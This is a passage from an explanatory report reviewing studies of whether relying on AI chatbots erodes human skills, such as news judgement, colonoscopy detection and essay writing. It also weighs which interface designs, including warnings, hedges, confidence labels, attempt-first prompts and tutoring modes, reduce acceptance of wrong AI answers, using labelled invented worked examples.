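Someone who does badly without AI may have lost the skill, but they may also be tired or disoriented by the sudden loss of help. Or they may have lost vigilance, meaning they can still do the task but have stopped looking carefully because the AI usually catches mistakes. The timing and conditions of a test can help distinguish these causes.

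| Reason for a low score without AI | Score straight after using AI | Score a week later, before using it again | Score a week later, after a warning to look carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness or disruption | Low | Normal | Normal |
| Lost vigilance | Low | Low or normal | Normal |
| Lost skill | Low | Low | Low |

Only the last row describes deskilling. To establish it, researchers also need a measurement from before people started using AI and a comparison group that spent the same weeks without AI, because scores can change for other reasons, such as boredom or harder questions. The best-known studies each lack at least one of these requirements.

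### A month of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot (GPT-4o with web search), which argued for the right answer for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants had good reason to trust it.

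| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before the chat (average of three sessions) | +21.3 points |
| Alone just after the chat, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Alone before the chat, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". The timing of the tests gives some reason to doubt this, because people who had lost the skill by week 4 should have done badly at the start of that session as well as at the end. The researchers suggest that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness lowered scores just after the chat, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

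But the scores from before the chat don't rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for their change runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The two declines differ by only 8.5 points, and if the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. So the scores from before and after the chat may have declined by similar amounts.

After the chat, accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Lost vigilance and lost skill would each produce this pattern. Suppose someone calls an item fake only after spotting a flaw, such as a shadow that points the wrong way, and spots one in 60% of fakes. If they start to look half as carefully, they will catch only 30% of fakes but still be right about real items, which have no such flaws. They would get the same scores if they instead forgot what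 the flaws look like. Telling half the participants that most of the remaining items were fake might have shown which was lost, though it could also have led them to call everything fake.

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that no group went through the month without the chatbot. People may simply have become bored by the third 40-minute session. The researchers also spread just 49 items across the sessions, so the fakes in week 4 may have been harder. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, so those who remained may not be typical.

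To look for signs of growing dependence, the researchers counted phrases such as "you're right" in participants' conversations with the chatbot. Agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, while expressions of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The rise in agreement could be dependence, or it could be a sensible response to a chatbot that had kept being right.

Participants' answers to open-ended questions about the chatbot are harder to use as evidence. The researchers sorted participants into five types, including "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers", but used the same participant's remark about being "fairly passive in this process" as an example of both.

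### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool was an image detector that marked possible growths on the screen. Doctors did not converse with it, so the study is evidence about the effects of using a skill less, not of a chatbot's tone or explanations.

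The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. All were done without AI, since the tool was on for some days and off for others. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

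The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

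Two other results give conflicting evidence about whether the patients had changed. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% found before the AI was introduced, though this difference could be chance. A change in the patients would explain why the rates with and without the AI were both lower than before, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and it should probably have fallen too if the later patients had been healthier. Advanced adenomas were rare, however, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

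Detection fell most in the centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand. The researchers note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why detection fell most there, but it explains less well why detection fell in all four centres.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. They cite two experiments whose results fit a loss of vigilance better than a loss of knowledge. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. In the other, doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support.

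### Later studies of the same question

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The study analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, whether or not it was an adenoma.

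| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI | Later | Was AI still in use on other days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyp of at least 5 mm) | 28.3% | 27.2% | No |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyp of at least 5 mm) | 31.9% | 36.3% | No |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, given the margin of error. A fall as large, in relative terms, as the main Polish estimate is outside that range, but the Polish estimate is also imprecise, so a small decline could fit both studies. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss when a doctor's attention slips.

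The Norwegian study had no comparison group without AI either. The less experienced doctors began the last phase an average of almost a year and a half after the first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of those seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), gives some reason to doubt that this explains the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. It followed a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them without AI. Detection without AI didn't decline while AI was in use in the other rooms, and doctors who had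 started with high detection rates continued to improve. But gains from three years of experience could have hidden a loss, and the study didn't randomise the use of AI.

In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as "hypothesis-generating" and call for better trials. One could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for six months, then have all of them work without it for a month. If the performance of doctors who had used AI fell for only a day or two, that would suggest disruption, while a fall that lasted the whole month would look much more like lost skill.

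### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 54 people who wrote essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and the rest had no tools. Electrodes on each person's scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, the group that wrote essays with ChatGPT had the weakest brain "connectivity", a measure of how strongly the signals from different electrodes are statistically related. This group also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later. The researchers call the long-term harm from such use "cognitive debt".

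These results describe people who were using ChatGPT at the time. Putting in less effort while using a tool doesn't show that a person's abilities have weakened, and people who can't quote a sentence that ChatGPT wrote may have perfectly good memories.

Only the fourth session, in which 18 people switched conditions, comes close to testing for lasting effects. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and their brain connectivity was weaker in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement.

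The study doesn't establish a decline, because the ChatGPT group didn't write an unaided essay at the start for comparison. By the fourth session, the group without tools had written three unaided essays in the laboratory and the ChatGPT group had written none, so any difference between them could reflect that missing practice. The people who switched also wrote on topics they had seen before, which could have changed how they approached the task.

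*Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with the study. Its calculations put the required sample at about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers often accept an 80% chance, which requires fewer people. Some results for particular essay topics rest on only two to four essays per group. The original researchers may also have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data, and it isn't clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests would produce.

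The EEG results are also hard to interpret. A "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a count of these connections doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the group without tools. Even a real drop in connectivity could mean that people were less motivated, had shifted their attention or were using a different strategy, so researchers have to examine people's writing to find out whether it has gotten worse.

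The evidence on memory has problems too. The paper's results section and discussion contradict each other about which of the two groups was better at quoting its essays in the fourth session. In the earlier sessions, people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people without tools. Stanković and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the idea that more outside help creates more cognitive debt. The finding is consistent with a simpler explanation, that people remember sentences they composed themselves.

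On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues ask readers to treat all their conclusions as preliminary. A stronger study would have everyone write an essay without help, randomly assign half to use ChatGPT for four months, and then have everyone write another essay without help a week after the last session. Teachers who didn't know who had used ChatGPT could mark both sets of essays.

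### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

People might lose a skill and be no worse off if a chatbot does the task better than they do and is always available. Few people mind, for example, that calculators have made them slower at long division. Using the chatbot could even improve the rest of their work by saving them time and attention.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this case for doctors in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths might spend less effort scanning each image and more on inspecting the whole bowel and deciding how to handle what they find. The letter calls this change "skill reallocation" and argues that it is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

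They also write, incorrectly, that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. Budzyń and colleagues found that one skill declined and didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Reallocation is a reasonable hypothesis, and a study could test it by recording how much of the bowel doctors inspect and how well they choose treatments.

**Catching the AI's errors.** A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so its user mainly has to notice typing mistakes, which takes only a rough sense of the right answer. A chatbot makes errors of its own, and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's working is also harder to inspect. A spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas, but a chatbot combines the intermediate steps into one fluent answer. People who have lost the skill may be unable to tell that the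 answer is wrong.

The harm from losing this skill depends on how often the chatbot errs. Suppose the office manager from the earlier example handles 500 leases and would get 5% of the dates wrong when working alone, or 25. The chatbot gets 2% wrong, or 10. A manager who is in practice catches half of these errors, which leaves 5 wrong dates. One who is out of practice catches a tenth, which leaves 9. The lost skill therefore adds four wrong dates, but the firm still has far fewer than the 25 it would have without a chatbot. If the chatbot got only one date in 500 wrong, the lost skill would add less than half a wrong date on average.

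The calculator argument therefore gets stronger as chatbots improve, at least when the errors are equally serious. It is weaker if the remaining errors are the most harmful ones, or the ones only an expert would catch. In another letter printed with the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors who wait for the AI to mark growths will miss the ones it doesn't detect.

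Checking may also take less skill than doing the whole job. The manager doesn't need to know how to draft a lease to notice an amendment on the last page. For some work, another tool can do much of the checking. A programmer can run tests on code that a chatbot wrote, for example, though someone still has to know whether the tests cover what matters.

The fall in accuracy on fake headlines in the study by Rani and colleagues is more worrying than a similar fall in spelling would be, if it turns out to last. People can see when they have a sum to do, so they know to use a calculator, but someone who doesn't suspect that a headline is fake won't ask a chatbot about it, however good the chatbot is.

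Some skills are worth keeping because people need them to learn others. A student who depends on a chatbot for fractions will have trouble with algebra, where the same operations appear with letters instead of numbers. This argument is mainly about failing to learn skills rather than losing them, and it applies less to adults who have already learned what they need, such as a retired engineer who forgets how to divide fractions. But working adults still have to learn new things, and a programmer who can no longer read code will find it harder to learn an unfamiliar library.

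People can lose access to a chatbot when it goes offline or when an employer bans its use with confidential documents. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and whether the work can wait. A manager can usually put off reading a lease until the next day, but a pilot can't put off landing a plane. In a reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

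How much harm this loss of skill does depends on how often doctors have to work without AI. Suppose that, as in the Polish figures, doctors who are used to AI really do find adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 when it is off. If a fault turned the AI off for 20 of every 1,000 patients, doctors would miss adenomas in about one extra patient. If a trial or a rota turned it off for half of the 1,000, they would miss adenomas in about 30 extra patients.

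The calculator argument therefore holds for tasks like formatting references for a journal. A chatbot can do this well, mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, nothing else depends on the skill, and the work can wait if the chatbot is down. The argument doesn't hold for reading a scan or judging whether a contract is safe to sign, at least while the AI makes serious errors that only a practised person would catch.

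## Which design changes reduce belief in wrong answers?

The remedy depends on why people accepted the wrong answer. If the office manager believed the wrong date because the chatbot sounded sure, a statement of uncertainty might have helped. If the manager stopped thinking once a date appeared, a chatbot that first asked for the manager's own date might have worked better. If the manager had doubts but didn't want to reread the whole lease, the chatbot could have shown every passage about notice, including the amendment on the last page.

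But a remedy that only makes people warier can leave them worse off.

### What a general warning costs

The user in the earlier example asked 100 questions, got 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and accepted 90% of both. Suppose this user works out the remaining questions alone and gets half of them right. (The earlier maximum of 74 assumed that someone who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one. Here, the user may arrive at the same answer independently.)

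| Invented example | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Worked out alone | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, accepts 90% of all answers | 72 | 18 | 10 (5 correct) | 77 |
| Blanket warning, accepts 70% of all answers | 56 | 14 | 30 (15 correct) | 71 |
| Targeted warning, accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 72 | 10 | 18 (9 correct) | 81 |

The blanket warning prevents four false beliefs but lowers the score by six, because it leads users to replace chatbot answers, which are right 80% of the time, with their own, which are right 50% of the time. The warning would help someone who knows more than the chatbot. A user who gets 90% right alone would see their score rise from 81 to 83.

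A blanket warning can also make sense when errors are dangerous. If the user leaves a question blank after rejecting the chatbot's answer, the warning removes 4 false beliefs and 16 true ones. The warning is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good.

### A disclaimer on every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a blanket warning and two other remedies on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time.

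One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw coloured highlights on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that left the reader to draw the conclusion.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad. The highlights and the unfinished argument made people follow wrong advice less often, but they seemed to make people follow correct advice less often too, though that drop could be chance. None of the remedies improved people's judgment of advice about the beans, and none detectably raised accuracy on either task.

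Surprisingly, the disclaimer did best, even though it was the same on every answer and so gave no clue about which ones to doubt. It may have prompted people to examine each argument. The result may also be due to chance, because it appeared on only one of the two tasks. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may learn to ignore it, as hospital staff do with alarms that sound too often.

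Their main measure divides the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow. A higher ratio means better judgment, but the ratio can rise while people's scores fall. If the user in the example went from accepting 90% of both right and wrong answers to accepting 60% of right ones and 50% of wrong ones, the ratio would rise from 1 to 1.2, but the score would drop from 77 to 69.

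### Hedges on wrong answers

The earlier experiment on medical questions placed hedges at random, so it couldn't show how well they work when they appear only on errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). A person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees the 24 available pieces but not the pattern, and the person can't see what the AI places. An instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece" may fit two pieces.

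The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these games, in which GPT-4.1 had placed the right piece 36% of the time. For each move, participants said whether they would accept it, undo it, question it or give a clearer instruction. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
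| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, added hedges only to wrong moves, people accepted 34% of the hedged moves, down from 59%. They accepted 74% of the right moves, down from 79%, but that drop could be chance. They also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong moves (37%, down from 51%), so the hedges probably made them somewhat warier in general.

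A real chatbot isn't told which of its answers are wrong, so the researchers also placed hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which they measured by asking it how likely each piece was to be the intended one. These hedges had no significant effect. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong moves they marked, but also from 87% to 49% for the right ones.

The main problem was that hedges based on the model's uncertainty barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong, but so were 64% of all the moves, so marking moves at random would have done almost as well. Participants were also judging someone else's game with nothing at stake, and players might respond differently when the result affects them.

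### Why a chatbot can't hedge only its errors

A hedge moves some decisions from the chatbot to the user. Suppose hedging makes a user accept 50% of answers instead of 90%. The user then works out an extra 40 of every 100 hedged answers alone and gets 20 of them right. This adds 20 correct answers if the hedged answers were all wrong, but loses 20 if they were all right. Hedges therefore help this user only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong.

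| Invented example, 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Hedges every error and nothing else | 20 | 0 | 81 |
| Hedges 80% of errors and 10% of right answers | 16 | 8 | 79 |
| Hedges 70% of errors and 30% of right answers | 14 | 24 | 75 |
| Hedges 60% of errors and 45% of right answers | 12 | 36 | 72 |

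The last row is close to what Poelitz and colleagues calculated for three models, the newest being GPT-5.5. Hedging whenever a model was more uncertain than usual would have flagged 57% to 68% of its wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of its right ones. The user in the example does little better with hedges that inaccurate than with a blanket warning.

On some other tasks, a model's confidence is a better guide to whether its answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence had a 75% to 78% chance of being higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. A signal of that strength would give results roughly like those in the fourth row, which are still worse than the results with no hedges.

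The puzzle may also explain why models miss their own errors. When the instructions were vague, the models became less certain, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models usually settled on one of the lookalikes almost as confidently as they would have chosen the right piece, rather than dividing their confidence between them. Similarly, a chatbot that overlooks the amendment to a lease may show little uncertainty about the date in the main clause.

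Even a very accurate chatbot can hedge mostly on right answers. If it gets 98 of 100 answers right and hedges on 5% of those, it will hedge on about five right answers and at most two wrong ones.

Whether a hedge helps also depends on the user. It helps when the chatbot's answer is less likely to be right than the user's own attempt, so the same hedge might help a lawyer but harm a first-time tenant. This assumes that users who doubt an answer fall back on their own judgment. If they check a reliable source instead, a hedge on a correct answer wastes some of their time, but they still end up with the right answer.

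### Labels and percentages

A chatbot can display its confidence beside the answer instead of changing the answer's wording. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one reply about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some replies were wrong, such as one that advised watering the plant every day. Depending on the group, the reply came with a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence message, icons for its sources, icons with matching wording, or nothing extra.

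People rated replies marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong replies differed by an equally small amount. No confidence display clearly changed how accurate people thought the reply was, compared with any other display or with none.

Participants rated a single screenshot and did not have to act on the reply. Even a small change in ratings could mean that some people would check an answer they would otherwise have accepted. But the results give developers little reason to expect a label to have much effect.

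Interviews with eight users suggest that confidence labels are weak partly because people interpret them differently. Some took confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean how much of the answer was accurate or how closely it followed a source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Someone who reads "85% confident" that way will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error. A label would also be unreliable if the model could not predict its own mistakes well.

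### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes users think before they can see or accept an AI's answer. It doesn't require the model to detect its own errors. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses make doctors reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

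In one experiment, 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which wasn't a chatbot, misread a quarter of the photos and suggested removing the wrong ingredient. In two designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In three others, called forcing designs, people had to press a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

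| Share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI, and their overall score hardly changed. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That loss on three quarters of the questions cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong.

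Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show whether having people attempt the question first works better than making them wait.

The researchers also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients by 21 points in the first group and 17 points in the second. On the harder task of choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement, the gains were 9 and 3 points, and only the 9-point gain was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing helps people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helps others. That is plausible, since a pause is of little use to people who don't spend it thinking, but the difference between the two groups' gains is small and uncertain.

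A company that chose designs by user ratings alone might drop the ones that protect people best. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But average liking was only slightly lower for the forcing designs, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.8, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Help only after an attempt

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested an attempt-first design with ChatGPT. They gave 130 people two brain teasers with five possible answers each: the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, which is about whether to switch doors in a game show. People without AI got 33% right, and people who could use ChatGPT at once got 49%. People first invited to answer alone got 38% on that attempt and 67% after they could use ChatGPT.

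This is weaker support for making people try first than it looks, because ChatGPT's replies in this experiment were always right. The attempt-first group opened about twice as many of them (1.3 per person, compared with 0.6), so the design may have worked by reducing underreliance, getting people to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. If the replies had been wrong, the same extra use might have led people to accept more errors. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test overreliance.

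The attempt-first group also saw each problem twice, which could have helped even without AI. The researchers dropped 17 people whose reports of using ChatGPT didn't match the records. Since 50 people remained in the group without AI and only 41 and 39 in the other two, most of the 17 probably came from the AI groups. Montgomery and colleagues warn about this kind of uneven exclusion.

Other experiments suggest that answering a question before seeing the AI's answer gives limited protection. Everyone in the study by Bo and colleagues answered alone first, but they got only 46% of the logic questions right with AI. They could have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded many participants to abandon a right answer they had already given. Answering first gives people something to compare with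 the chatbot's answer, but they still have to judge which is better.

### Answers that are easier to check

In the puzzle experiment, adding a precise description of the piece to the AI's message reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57%, while acceptance of right moves stayed at 79%. This was the most selective change in the experiment, and it didn't require knowing which moves were wrong. The description added only about five words. It worked because participants knew which piece the instruction had asked for and could compare it with the piece described. A chatbot that reads leases could similarly state which clauses it had used, but this would help only a manager who knew that there was also an amendment.

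Users who lack such knowledge need evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links made participants less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, although most participants never opened a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw the verdict and its level of certainty, and could click to reveal two short documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

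Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Easier access probably explains part of the difference from Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differed too. Participants here had five minutes, and their only task was to check a claim.

People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They did about as well whether the AI explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. People given no explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% for the two kinds of explanation), which may have made up for not having one.

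The study can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every participant had access to it. A comparison group that saw the same verdicts without the documents would have shown this. The researchers also chose relevant documents and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable, but a real chatbot may retrieve a poor source or quote a good one misleadingly.

Judging answers this well doesn't guarantee a better score. If the user in the 100-question example accepted 73% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, then guessed on the rest with a 50% chance of being right, they would score about 76, slightly below the 77 they got by accepting almost everything. If they instead researched the questions whose answers they had rejected and got 90% of them right, they would score about 89. Evidence is therefore most useful when it helps users find the right answer as well as reject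 a wrong one.

### Clarifying questions can backfire

Some chatbots now ask what a user wants before answering, which should make their answers more suitable. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that these questions also make people less careful. Each of the 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. The assistant's reply met every requirement in one decision and failed to meet one requirement in each of the other two, for example by recommending a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

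Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. The assistant's reply then matched those preferences, even when it failed to meet a requirement.

| Accepted the reply unchanged | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reply met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Reply broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

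Acceptance rose by similar amounts in both rows, so the questions didn't help people tell good replies from faulty ones. People who answered them also spent less time reading the reply (55 seconds on average, compared with 81).

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Participants who were asked for their preference got replies that suited them better, while the others got replies based on a randomly chosen preference and so had more reasons to want changes. The share of faulty replies in which people pointed out the fault fell from 38% to 30%, but the drop could be due to chance.

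The evidence of harm is clearer within the group that answered questions. They accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was in another part. They also pointed out fewer of the faults in parts they had been asked about (23% compared with 37%). When the assistant had asked about installation and then followed their preference, people seem to have assumed the rest of the installation plan was right too.

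The experiment fixed the number of faulty replies in advance, but in real use, clarifying questions can prevent mistakes. If people accept 52% of faulty replies after clarifying questions and 39% without them, the questions must prevent a quarter of the faulty replies to keep the number accepted the same. For example, users would accept about eight of 20 faulty replies without questions and about eight of 15 with them.

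## Which design changes protect skill?

A chatbot could stop misleading the office manager and still leave the manager out of practice. Suppose it gets 490 of the firm's 500 lease dates right and marks only the ten wrong ones as uncertain. The manager works out those ten alone and the firm misses no deadlines, but the manager now searches ten leases a year instead of 500.

A design protects a skill only if it leaves users the part of the work that exercises that skill. Some remedies for false belief do this. For example, a manager who has to enter a date for each lease before seeing the chatbot's must still read all 500 leases. A manager who only checks the clause that the chatbot quotes gets less practice, because the chatbot has already done the searching.

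### One problem answered two ways

Scaffolding is help, such as hints and questions, that leaves the learner to do the reasoning. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the original price of a coat that costs $60 after a 25% discount. Students often mistakenly add 25% to $60 and get $75.

An answer-first chatbot replies that the full price was $80, because $60 is 75% of it and 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. This is correct and clear, but the student can copy it without working out what the 25% is a percentage of.

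A hint-first tutor gives the student one piece of the reasoning, for example that the discount is a quarter of the full price, not a quarter of $60. A question-first tutor asks what share of the full price the customer paid. If the student answers $75, the tutor can ask them to take 25% off $75. The result is $56.25 rather than $60, so the student sees the mistake and practises a check that works on other problems.

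OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks guiding questions suited to the student's goal and level, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning, and Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode.

Study mode is ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other specialists. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the company chose this approach because instructions are quick to revise, even though it results in "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". Study mode has to work out each problem's solution and likely mistakes itself, whereas GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment had them in its instructions. If study mode gets the coat problem wrong, its questions could lead the student to the wrong answer of $75.

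### Do learners gain, or only avoid a loss?

GPT Tutor avoided a loss but produced no detectable gain. Some newer trials have found gains.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks, while the others kept their usual lessons. The Guided Learning classes then scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher on a maths test (margin of error 0.03 to 0.49 SD), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

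These students learned more than they would have without AI, but the trial can't show that Gemini's questions were the reason. No classroom used ordinary Gemini for comparison. The Guided Learning lessons also had a set structure, in which the teacher introduced the aims, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and then the class discussed what they had found. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so the training alone doesn't explain the gain.

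Stronger students benefited more. The effect grew by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each extra SD a student scored on the initial test, so a student one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. The researchers suspect that weaker students gained less because they were less motivated, read less well and were less familiar with computers.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. The control group prepared for two exams using ordinary online resources such as Google and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems reduced their study time, their scores were not distinguishable from the control group's. OpenAI published these results before finishing the analysis,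 and the trial had no group with ordinary ChatGPT.

Other trials compare AI tutors with human ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi studied 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching, did at least as well on every measure as those who chatted with human tutors. But the result applies only to supervised AI, because expert tutors checked each of LearnLM's messages before sending it. They approved 76% of the messages with at most one or two characters changed. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Both kinds of tutor could see a student's earlier mistakes, but not the questions on the final test.

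*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites an average gain of 0.29 SD from structured human tutoring. People therefore probably learn more from an AI that matches human tutors than with no tutor, although a few chat sessions may teach them less than a full tutoring programme.

### Ordinary chatbots can help too

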